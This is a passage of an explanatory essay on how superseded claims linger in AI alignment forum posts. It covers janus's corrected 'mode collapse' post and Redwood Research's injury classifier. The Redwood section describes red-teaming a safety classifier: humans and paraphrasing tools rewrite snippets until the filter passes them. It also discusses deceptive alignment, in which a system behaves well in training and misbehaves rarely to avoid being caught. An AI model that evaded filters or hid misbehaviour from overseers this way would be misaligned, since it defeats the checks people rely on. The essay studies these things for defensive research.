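# Outdated claims without warning labels in informal AI alignment writing

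## How alignment arguments are published and how they go out of date

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend. Much of its literature is posts that authors publish on public web forums and blogs without peer review. These posts stay online for years, usually unchanged. During that time, an author may abandon the argument, an experiment may contradict the result, or laboratories may build AI systems quite unlike the ones the author had in mind. The term *superseded claim* covers all three cases. Only some superseded claims have a warning at the top of the post, and newcomers have little way of telling the rest from the field's current views.

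### Where the arguments appear

The oldest of the main venues is LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, and his writing attracted people who cared about both reasoning and alignment, according to the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) by Ruby, a member of the site's team. The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for technical research. It launched on 29 October 2018, after a beta version that July, and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*. The EA Forum covers many topics, including alignment, and belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to do the most good. Researchers also write on personal blogs, and companies such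 as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own blogs.

The founders of the Alignment Forum deliberately chose a forum over a journal. The team argued in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that immediate publication and rating by votes would serve a young field better than journals or conferences. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. As a rule of thumb, the team welcomed posts about anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague at a workshop. It also hoped that the Forum would become the field's archive and library, and a place where beginners catch up. These goals are awkward to combine, because workshop remarks go out of date much sooner than library books.

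Defenders of publishing on forums mostly cite speed. One commenter under the LessWrong post *Publish or perish*, who had just moved there from neuroscience, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". The commenter added that referees discuss a journal article in private while blog readers argue in the open, and that tags could separate rigorous work from quick notes. This is a fair case for using forums to discuss new ideas, but it has little bearing on readers who find a post years later.

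The best-developed complaint about forums comes from Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned peer-reviewed alignment journal. They wrote in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) that forums escape the inertia of journals "at the expense of quality certification and institutional legitimacy", and that fashion can decide which work gets scrutiny at all. They want reviewers to write a short guide to each accepted paper, covering whom it is for, what it contributes and what caveats apply. This would give readers a label from the start, but reviewers would write it at acceptance, before the paper's claims had time to go out of date. *The Alignment Journal*, a later announcement, describes a plan to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

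LessWrong's moderators look at every new post, sort it into spam, "personal blogpost" or "frontpage", and may reject work by new users. In 2021 only some 50 to 100 members could post directly to the Alignment Forum. Anyone else's submission waited in a queue for up to three days, while the same text appeared on LessWrong immediately. These checks are for fit and general quality. Interested readers are left to judge whether the argument is right and to revisit it later, although LessWrong users also vote on older posts in a yearly review. One criterion for the frontpage is that a post should be "timeless", by which the team means that it should not be about recent events.

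### What happens to a post afterwards

Readers' votes add up to a post's public score, called *karma*, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. Ruby asks people to upvote when they want to see more of something, so karma records how readers received a post and does not automatically fall when the argument fails. In 2022 LessWrong introduced separate votes on agreement, but for comments rather than posts.

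The homepage ranks recent posts with a formula from the technology site Hacker News, which weighs votes against age, so even a popular post soon moves down the page. After that, people find it through a link, a search engine, a reading list or the archive page, which can sort all posts by karma regardless of age. Readers still see the post's karma. The moderators also pick about three posts a week to send to a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. If the author later adds a warning, it appears on the web page but not in the emails already sent.

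An author can edit the text under the same address. LessWrong keeps a version history, which a developer of the site introduced in *New versions of posts in "Map and Territory" and "How To Actually Change Your Mind"*, a notice about revised editions of two of Yudkowsky's books. A small icon by the date opens the older versions (on desktop only, at first). The scheme had three grades of edit:

- A major update marks the existing comments as outdated.
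- A minor update adds information that readers should hear about, and leaves the old comments standing.
- A patch, such as a corrected typo, notifies nobody, though a link to a specific version still shows the original wording.

The developer's reason was that many comments complained about problems the new editions had fixed. The system therefore deals with criticism that becomes outdated as the text improves. A superseded post has the opposite problem, because its text is outdated and the newer information is in the comments.

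Other websites do not handle this much better. As *Versioning prose* points out, Wikipedia keeps every edit, so the important ones are hard to find, and a "last modified" date can mean different things on different sites. A page modified last month may have had its argument rewritten or only a link repaired.

Critics can answer in a comment or in a post of their own. Corrections tend to be late comments, which one reader argued under the *LessWrong FAQ* are at a disadvantage. Most people look only at the highest-scoring comments, and early comments collect votes while traffic is high, so a good comment that arrives late stays near the bottom. The reader proposed ranking comments by (*u* + *a*)/(*v* + *b*), where *u* is the comment's upvotes, *v* is the number of page views since it appeared, and *a*/*b* is the average ratio of upvotes to views. This would rank late comments by the share of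 readers who liked them. Someone replied that they thought the site had already changed its default order, so the complaint may be out of date. Authors with enough karma (50 on a personal blogpost, 2,000 on a frontpage post) can also delete comments under their own work, including corrections, although a public log records deletions.

A rebuttal in a separate post is less visible on the original page. LessWrong pages list later posts and comments that link to them, with titles, dates and scores. The list under the *LessWrong FAQ* has about forty entries, most of them monthly welcome threads. In a list like that, a rebuttal helps readers only if its title shows that it is one.

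A correction to a post may not reach every copy of it. The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database, so an edit on one appears on the other. The EA Forum's crossposting tool also carries edits across, but each site keeps its own comments, so a correction in the comments on one doesn't appear on the other. Ebooks, archive snapshots and reposts on unconnected sites keep the post as it was when someone copied it.

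Readers who arrive from a search see the title, author, date, karma and text, plus any warning the author has put at the top. They have to scroll down to see the comments, and the version history is behind an icon that a newcomer has no reason to notice. Only a suspicious reader would search for a rebuttal on another site.

### Dropped, undercut, lapsed or merely disputed

Only the author can confirm that they have dropped a claim, and they often have the least reason of anyone to reread the post. A dropped claim may still be true, since people abandon correct arguments too. How much an author's change of mind counts against a claim depends on the reasons for it.

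Evidence can undercut a claim whether or not its author agrees. Someone repeats the experiment, checks the alleged fact or tries the method on harder cases, and gets a different result. This is the easiest kind of supersession to mark because there is usually a dated document to cite.

Lapsed assumptions are harder to catch. Many alignment arguments have the form "if AI systems are built like this, then that will go wrong". If laboratories end up building them another way, the argument may still be valid, and its author may still stand by it, but it no longer describes the systems that exist. No single event prompts anyone to add a warning. Authors could help by naming the assumption in advance. For example, *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*, a reading list from April 2026, recommends an essay on the nature of large language models (LLMs) and says it should stay useful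 for as long as AI development stays "within the LLM paradigm", so a reader in 2035 will know what to check.

A claim is disputed rather than outdated when competent people disagree about it and nothing has settled the question. Its author may still defend it, and calling it outdated takes a side. Readers also call an argument outdated when they are thinking of a different one. A commenter under the EA Forum post *Alignment is not that hard* complained that the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, is "a simplified example being misunderstood as the actual concern".

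### The machine learning that older posts assumed

To judge whether an assumption has lapsed, a reader needs four ideas.

The first is the agent that maximizes a *utility function* *U*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over outcomes *o* of *P*(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*). It will sacrifice anything *U* leaves out if doing so raises expected utility. If *U* assigns value to a clean floor but none to an unbroken vase, the agent will smash the vase whenever that makes a clean floor slightly more likely. Much early alignment writing is about how hard it would be to write a *U* without such gaps.

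In *reinforcement learning*, the system being trained is in some situation *s* at each step, takes an action *a*, and gets a score *R*(*s*, *a*) from the *reward function*. The training algorithm changes the system so that it collects more reward overall, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The reward function determines which behaviour training strengthens. It is easy to confuse with a utility function, which looks similar on paper but has a different role. The definition of a reward function leaves open whether the trained system has any goal, and whether that goal is reward.

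*Pretraining* a language model involves no such score. At each point in an enormous amount of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nobody writes down what the model should value, but it still learns a great deal about what people value, because people write about their values all the time.

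Developers then usually apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), where *r* is the learned score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, typically with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. The EA Forum essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* summarizes this as training on raters' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It argues that RLHF works pretty well on current models but will probably fail on superhuman ones, because humans could not reliably judge their work.

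Posts from the 2000s and early 2010s generally assume a utility maximizer, and many from the later 2010s assume an agent that learns from a reward function. One reason, which *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* mentions, is that the pioneers started work before deep learning took off. A *pre-language-model framing* is a way of posing the alignment problem that dates from before large language models became the main route to capable AI. Such a framing is not automatically wrong. Laboratories now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems, and this has made some of the older worries about reward functions relevant again.

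### Are newcomers misled?

The most direct testimony is in the comments under *Welcome & FAQ!*, a page that recommends four introductory series of posts. One reader found the page in late 2021, took it "quite seriously/literally" and started with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, because it was listed first. The reader found it a confusing introduction and did not realise for a while that anything important existed beyond the four series. Another commenter said the list had become even more outdated since then and had nothing on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). About a year and a half after the FAQ appeared, the team agreed and offered to use any replacement paragraph that someone sent. In August 2026 the page still listed the same four series.

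This story is good evidence that a beginner may follow an old list exactly, and that a page may stay unfixed after someone agrees to fix it. But the reader ended up confused about where to start rather than believing something false, and offered the story as a single data point.

*Problems of people new to AI safety and my project ideas* reports a clinical psychologist's interviews with 14 newcomers. Almost all of them found the field hard to navigate. Some said that important material was scattered across LessWrong, personal blogs, Twitter and news sites, though most reported no trouble keeping up. The interviewees came mostly from one alignment Slack group and had volunteered to talk about their problems. The reported problems do not include outdated claims, but this is weak reassurance, since a person who believes an outdated claim does not know it is outdated and so cannot report it.

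Old texts still circulate. *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training* lists *Embedded Agency* and Paul Christiano's "Prosaic Alignment" among the works "frequently found in reading lists", and recommends both. It also recommends a book from 1929 and two Stanisław Lem stories from 1973 for their foresight, so age alone doesn't show that a text is outdated. The evidence is thin. It makes it plausible that outdated claims mislead newcomers, but measuring the harm would require asking newcomers what they believe and comparing their answers with what authors have since withdrawn.

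### What to ask about a superseded post

A *status note* is text that anyone adds to a post after publication to tell readers how its claims now stand. A *non-endorsement note* is a status note in which the author says they no longer hold the view or no longer recommend the post. A *correction* is a public statement that a specific claim was wrong, along with the correct claim if anyone knows it. A *retraction* publicly withdraws a work or its main claim and normally leaves the text readable. Journals have formal procedures for retractions.

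How quickly a flawed post gets a warning depends partly on who finds the flaw. An author can edit the post the same afternoon, while an outsider can only comment, write a rebuttal or persuade the author. The delay matters because everyone who reads the post between the discovery and the warning reads it without one. A warning above the first paragraph reaches nearly every reader of the page, but a remark in a comment thread or on another site reaches very few. Copies of the post need the warning too, since a reader may never see the original.

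The last question, whether the old claim kept circulating, is the hardest to answer. Links and citations show which posts refer to the claim, but someone has to read each post to find out whether it repeats the claim or criticizes it.

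## A wrong fact about training: the "mode collapse" post of 2022

On 8 November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the alignment company Conjecture, published a post about odd behaviour in one of OpenAI's language models. In the title, janus attributed the behaviour to RLHF. OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, and eleven days later janus added a correction at the top of the page. This is an easy case of a superseded claim because the error concerned a plain fact and janus corrected it quickly, but people kept citing the post for the old claim.

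### What janus observed

The post, now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, compares two models that OpenAI offered to the public at the time. *davinci* was the original GPT-3, a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. OpenAI had trained *text-davinci-002* further to follow instructions. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1, it samples from the probabilities it computed. At temperature 1, two runs on an open-ended prompt should normally differ.

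janus gave both models the question "Are bugs real?" The answers from davinci varied widely. Those from text-davinci-002 were nearly all the same short essay, which opened by denying that the question has any one answer and closed by leaving it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. The model's probability for most of the tokens was very high, frequently above 99%. Multiplication shows what this does to a whole answer. A model that gives 99% to each of 20 successive tokens will write the same 20 tokens in 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its runs. At 90% per token, the figure is 12%.

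Most of the remaining randomness was in how the answer began. A commenter who tried the bare question on text-davinci-002 found a 38% probability that the answer would open with "Yes", 36% for "There" (usually the start of an evasive reply saying there is no simple answer) and 12% for "B", which always led to "Bugs are real." Another reader got the same result and said the post had led them to expect about 90% for the evasive reply. That reply was therefore one of a few stock answers, and janus's presentation made it look more dominant than it was.

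Edits to the essay also did little to change how it ended. janus changed a word near the beginning, let the model continue at temperature 0, and got almost the same ending. Then janus inserted a remark that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, and the final sentence came out word for word as before. janus called such an end point an *attractor*. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

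Random numbers gave a cleaner test because the correct distribution is known. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 had a tall spike at 97. For a roll of a fair die, a commenter measured text-davinci-002's probability of a six at more than 73%.

A standard measure of this kind of variety is *entropy*, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. If a die lands on six 73% of the time and the other five faces are equally likely, its entropy is about 1.47 bits.

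janus called the phenomenon *mode collapse*, a term from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model that can get stuck producing a few outputs over and over.

### Why RLHF got the blame

The RLHF explanation seemed reasonable because pretraining penalizes unfounded confidence. If two tokens are equally likely to come next, a model that gives each of them 50% has an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while a model that gives them 99% and 1% has an average loss of 2.31. Reinforcement learning has no such penalty, since it pushes the model towards whatever scores best, so a model that was 99% sure of an arbitrary answer looked like a result of it.

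janus also had two examples from models that really had gone through RLHF. OpenAI had once trained a summarizing model too hard against its reward model, and the summaries all came out in one template, with the same misspellings. The other example was an anecdote from Paul Christiano about his time at OpenAI, where a team accidentally overtrained a model to produce text with positive sentiment. Whatever story it was given to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party.

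OpenAI's model names made the mistake easier to make. In a paper, OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for models trained with RLHF, and its documentation listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. Only a sidenote in an OpenAI blog post mentioned that the public versions were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. janus found the sidenote on the day of the correction.

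The method itself became public in late November, when OpenAI put up an index of its models for researchers. A commenter under janus's announcement, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, passed on the news that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with something called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". This is *supervised fine-tuning*: the model simply carries on with next-token training, but on a chosen set of texts. For FeedME, OpenAI chose demonstrations by human writers and model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. No reward model scores the new model's attempts during training. The next model, text-davinci-003, did get RLHF. The data company Scale described the same difference between the two in Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

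Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, told a commenter that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, with probably very few from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002's narrowness may have come from them, and the old title, though wrong about the training method, would be partly right about the source of the behaviour.

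### The correction

janus announced the correction on 19 November 2022. The old title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", and janus cut the last three words. A new section headed "Important correction" went in above the summary. It told readers that several credible sources had provided evidence against RLHF, and that they should mentally substitute "mystery method" wherever the post gave RLHF as the training method of text-davinci-002. janus left the rest of the text alone, published the separate announcement with the corrected fact in its title, and added a comment under the original post.

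This is a good status note by the standards of forum writing because it is at the top and identifies both the wrong claim and the parts of the post that janus thought still stood. But the body is unchanged. The summary still describes text-davinci-002 as a model that has undergone RLHF training, and the part about random numbers still includes the question of why RLHF made it so biased. A reader who follows a link to the middle of the page sees the old claim without a warning.

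The note is also out of date. It describes the training method as unknown "pending further revelations". The method, FeedME, was revealed within the month, but janus never added it to the section, and the information is in the comments instead.

The copy of *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) on Conjecture's website has the new title and the correction, under the original date of 8 November. Subscribers to LessWrong's mailing list presumably have an email with the old title, because a moderator had picked the post for special promotion before the correction. The moderator later wrote that they would probably not have promoted it had they known about the error.

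janus was candid about how the error happened, and could not remember how the assumption had become unquestioned. For months janus had talked to dozens of people about the strange things the model did "due to RLHF", and nobody objected. Some of those people seemed likely to know, so their silence felt like confirmation. (The acknowledgements thank people at OpenAI and Anthropic for useful discussions.) Many others on Twitter and LessWrong assumed the same thing, and janus apologized for contributing to a "misinformation cascade".

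Open argument, which forum publishing's defenders value, was little help here because the relevant knowledge was inside OpenAI, apart from one sidenote that hardly anyone had noticed.

### Citations after the correction

In early 2023, a long argument took place in the comments of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One participant objected to RLHF on the grounds that it distorts a model's picture of the world in unintuitive ways, and pointed to janus's work on mode collapse. Another replied that the work concerned a model trained with FeedME, so it was evidence that supervised fine-tuning can produce strange output and not evidence about RLHF. (The reply described the FeedME data as human-written examples and left out the model outputs, so even the person correcting the record had it slightly wrong.)

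The first participant answered that the post also contained examples from RLHF models, and agreed that the worry applied to supervised fine-tuning too. This is a fair defence, but without the experiments, the only evidence left is an overtrained summarizer and a story about weddings.

The claim also appears in a longer paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (February 2023), which calls it "pretty well-understood" that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often show mode collapse, and cites a source abbreviated "Jan22a". One of the forum posts in the same series links to janus's post, so this is almost certainly the source. The paper's sentence may well be true, but janus's post consists mostly of experiments on a model that OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning, as a notice above them explains.

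More than two years after the correction, someone on the forum who had evidently never come across it presented the discovery as new. The 2025 post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), describes the mismatch as not widely known and treats it as a definitive case of OpenAI lying about its research. A comment dated 10 February 2025 linked back to janus's announcement. The discussion also included the milder view that OpenAI had not explicitly lied but had written documentation that was easy to misread.

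### The comparison with an RLHF model

Once text-davinci-003 was available, people could run janus's prompts on a model that had definitely been through RLHF. Conjecture did this in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, published on 20 March 2023. The post compares the next-token entropy of a base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 when the prompt calls for a random number. For the 101 integers from 0 to 100, the maximum entropy is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. The post plots the entropies without printing their values, so the results are about which models had higher entropy.

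On janus's main prompt, the RLHF model did not show the spike at 97. On a differently worded request, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, although text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer with a number in the range, which weakens the comparison. Across four prompts (two of janus's and two that imitated a programming session), no model was consistently the most or least varied. OpenAI's interface did not reveal the probability of every token, so the charts have error bars for the missing probability.

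The comparison also first used the wrong base model, davinci. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both later models on code-davinci-002, as janus had guessed in a footnote. The main entropy results now use code-davinci-002.

The follow-up also revisited janus's strangest example. janus had asked text-davinci-002 for a story, in the clipped style of the message board 4chan, about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. The narrator kept walking out just as the plot got started. Conjecture ran a similar prompt ten times on the base model, davinci. The narrator left in six of the ten stories, and three got stuck in repetition. Walking out was apparently a likely continuation for davinci too. But these runs used a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output, so they are poor evidence of how varied davinci normally was.

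There was also a theoretical argument. The usual RLHF penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*, Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over all answers *y*, where π is the trained model and π₀ the pretrained one. If the divergence is small, the entropy cannot have changed much. Ordinary fine-tuning generally has no such penalty, so one might expect it to reduce the entropy more. By the post's own account, the bound may be too loose to matter in practice.

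One commenter thought that single-token entropy was the wrong measure, because a model can vary its words at every step and still end every story with a wedding. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's. The follow-up's author agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure, and had tried comparing whole answers by their embeddings (lists of numbers meant to capture meaning), but gave up because similar texts came out far apart. The post also acknowledges OpenAI's report that RLHF had made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable.

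The follow-up shows convincingly that the spike at 97 belonged to text-davinci-002 and did not carry over to the RLHF model, but it is much weaker as a general defence of RLHF. It also argues that text-davinci-002 probably did not inherit its narrowness from RLHF outputs, because text-davinci-003 is not narrow. That doesn't follow, because those outputs came from models that were older than text-davinci-002 and may have behaved quite differently from text-davinci-003.

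janus's correction section does not mention the follow-up. It appears on the page only in the list of posts that link there, where it is eighth.

### Does preference training reduce variety?

Evidence gathered since the post, none of which depends on text-davinci-002, indicates that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning does make a model's output less diverse. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cited four studies for this claim. The literature review in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that experiments have found repetitive text and a narrower range of style and meaning, even where several different answers would be valid. Similar effects occur when developers fine-tune on preferences in other ways.

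Part of the reason is that a reward model scores one answer at a time. It has no way to tell that the model has given the same joke to everyone who asked. A commenter under janus's post quoted an experiment with ChatGPT in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes were the same 25. (There was no base model for comparison, so this shows low variety but not its cause.)

A small calculation shows how training then narrows the output. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer with probability *p* and reward *r* gets a push of *p*(*r* − *r̄*), where *r̄* is the model's current average reward. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, with reward 1, and C is bad, with reward 0. The model starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so *r̄* is 0.8. A gets a push of 0.12 and B a push of 0.04, so A pulls further ahead only because it started out more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level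 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to this objective of maximizing expected reward and proposes "inverse probability scaling", which, as the name suggests, is meant to cancel the factor *p*.

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) gives a toy example with two equally likely replies, in which a single update raises the probability of the better-scoring one from 50% to 73%. Real training algorithms limit the size of each step, as the paper notes, so the example illustrates the direction of the effect but not its size.

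The KL penalty protects against mode collapse less than Conjecture hoped in its follow-up. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β), where π₀(*y*) is the answer's probability under the pretrained model and *r*(*y*) is its reward. Suppose the pretrained model finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.5. If β is 0.1, the better answer becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other, which is left with less than 1%. A stronger penalty preserves more variety but also lets the model learn less from the ratings. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites a conference paper from the same year by GX-Chen and colleagues, whose title states that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty "Is Designed to Mode Collapse".

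Some of this narrowing is deliberate. A commenter told janus that if a model's evidence makes a statement 80% likely to be true, users want it to answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" in four runs out of five. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that mode collapse might be desirable for safety. But users don't want a simulated die to keep landing on six, and people who use models to write fiction generally want more than one plot.

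The broader claim also covers more than RLHF. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the essayist Gwern's website, attributes the loss of diversity to post-training in general (whatever developers do to a model after pretraining), including instruction-tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. FeedME is also a form of post-training. It used no reinforcement learning, but it trained the model on the outputs that human raters liked best. janus's experiments are therefore still decent evidence that training on such selected outputs can narrow what a model produces. They cannot show that reinforcement learning makes the narrowing worse, because OpenAI used none on the model janus tested. Researchers are still working out how much each stage of post-training contributes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* cites, among others, a 2026 paper called "Where Does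 Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?"

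## An overstated result: Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research, a young alignment nonprofit, published the results of its attempt to build a filter that would block every story continuation in which someone gets hurt. The filter blocked nearly all of them, but people who set out to fool it still could. The first blog post about the project was so upbeat that a reader could miss this, and a few months later the team publicly regretted the impression it had given. Unlike janus, who had got a fact wrong, Redwood reported measurements that mostly held up, but its post overstated what they showed.

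### The task

When Redwood Research announced the project, the aim was to modify a fiction-writing language model so that it never continued a story by describing an injury, without losing much quality. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe what the team built. A generator reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. The generator was GPT-Neo, a freely available language model, which the team trained further on fan fiction. This training covered only the files that came first in alphabetical order, so the model saw a lot of Alex Rider, a teenage spy. He made it into the title of a popular account of the project, Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*

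The team trained a second, smaller model, the classifier, instead of trying to make the generator itself safer. The classifier judges whether a proposed sentence introduces a new injury or reveals that an old one was worse than it seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, including illness and death. The generator produces sentences until the classifier accepts one, up to a limit of 100 attempts.

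A classifier that rejects everything would never let an injury through, so the team also had to measure how much the filter lowered the quality of the text. They asked people to compare pairs of continuations and worked out how often people would prefer a filtered one to an unfiltered one. A result of 50% means that filtering does not lower quality.

The classifier gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and the filter rejects anything above a threshold. While choosing among classifiers, the team set the threshold so that the KL divergence between filtered and unfiltered output was 0.5. A filter that accepts a fraction *a* of sentences multiplies the probability of each accepted sentence by 1/*a*, so the divergence is log(1/*a*). If the acceptance rate is the same for every prompt, a divergence of 0.5 corresponds to accepting about 61% of sentences. The resulting thresholds were around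 0.002, so the filter accepted only sentences that the classifier rated as extremely safe. In the final tests the filter rejected about a third of the proposed sentences with almost no loss of quality.

### Why injuries stood in for catastrophes

Ziegler explained the reasoning in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He divided alignment into two problems, an idea he credited to Paul Christiano. The first is that people may be unable to tell whether an AI system's action was good. The second is that, even if they can tell, checking every action may be too slow or expensive once the system is in use, and a single bad action could be irreversible.

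The injury task isolates the second problem. People can easily recognize an injury in a story, but nobody can write a program that defines one. The team treated each injury as a disaster, so even very low failure rates were too high. If each action fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.003% and *n* is 100,000, that chance is about 95%.

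Ziegler was particularly worried about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. Such a system might wait for a clear sign that training is over, or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that nobody is likely to catch it in training. The team therefore measured how hard it is to find an input that fools the classifier and how often the classifier fails on ordinary text. Ziegler said these measurements correspond only "very loosely" to the two strategies, and the experiment didn't involve a deceptive system.

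### Three ways to attack the classifier

*Adversarial training* means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and then training it on them. Ziegler and colleagues started with a baseline classifier, trained on 166,210 snippets (a prompt plus a continuation), of which human labellers had marked about 10% as injurious. They then collected new examples from three kinds of adversary:

- Contractors without special tools wrote snippets of their own. They could submit one if they thought it contained an injury and the classifier's score was below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples.
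- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them, which added 12,514 examples. Only 21% were injurious, so many paraphrases had lost the injury.
- Contractors with a rewriting tool started from an injurious snippet and edited it until the score fell. The tool highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

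The paper reproduces one session in which the snippet was about searching for survivors among a hundred bodies. Over 23 minutes of substitutions and manual edits, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.002, and the prose became barely coherent.

The contractors could write continuations that the generator would hardly ever produce. The team intentionally made the test harsher than ordinary use in this way, because a future AI system might look for gaps in a filter.

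### What the numbers show

To test the classifiers on ordinary text, the team drew 100,033 new snippets at random, of which 2,447 were injurious. The baseline classifier and the classifier trained on all three kinds of attack each missed two of them.

To turn these misses into a failure rate, Ziegler and colleagues weighted each sentence by 1/*a*, where *a* is the acceptance rate for its prompt. The generator keeps producing sentences when the classifier rejects them, so even a prompt with an acceptance rate of one in 100 usually ends up with an accepted sentence. Counting all accepted sentences in the test set equally would give such prompts too little weight.

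| Measure | Baseline classifier | After all adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in filtered output, ordinary text | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Without a filter, about 2.4% of sentences introduced an injury, so filtering cut the rate roughly 800-fold. This is the most impressive number in the paper, but it came from the baseline classifier with a strict threshold, not from adversarial training. The small further drop to 0.002% is well within the margin of error, since the 95% intervals run from zero to 0.007% and from zero to about 0.006%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, as the paper acknowledges, because the estimates depend on a handful of misses. Some of those are arguable. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good last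 time", but he may have been drunk rather than injured.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool, but it only doubled the time needed to find a failure. Someone paid to look for one could still find it in under half an hour with the tool. Many of these failures were borderline, partly because a misunderstanding with the labelling company left the test labels without an "Unsure" option, so doubtful cases often counted as injuries.

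The best evidence for adversarial training comes from testing each classifier on the attacks written against the others. The final classifier caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier ones. The snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that the training fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

### The first post

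Redwood Research presented these results on the Alignment Forum in *High-stakes alignment via adversarial training*. In the opening paragraph, Redwood reported that adversarial training improved robustness to all three adversaries without hurting ordinary performance, then described the work as "progress towards techniques that may substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment".

A careful reader could find the limits in the post itself, which attributes the 0.003% figure to the baseline classifier and states that adversarial training did not help on ordinary text. But these facts appear under headings such as "Adversarial training improved adversarial robustness", and the post never compares the outcome with the original goal of a system that never fails.

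One commenter asked whether the project had worked. They had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Ziegler called this an excellent question and wished the post had said more about it. He had also hoped for more, but thought the classifier was quite robust by the standards of ordinary machine learning models. He guessed that someone without tools would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure.

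The post said that finding a failure cost $8 with the rewriting tool and would cost $10,000 by labelling random text, making the tool about a thousand times cheaper. Another reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. Ziegler agreed. A direct comparison had since shown that the tool made contractors about twice as fast at finding weak examples, though he believed the gain was larger for blatant ones. The thousandfold figure is still in the post.

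In the interview with Filan, which came out in August 2022, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" compared with what the team had hoped for.

### What "Takeaways" admitted

On 17 September 2022 Ziegler, under the username dmz, published a second post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). It began by describing the team's goal of building a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. The team believed this would have been the first deep learning system to avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe so reliably.

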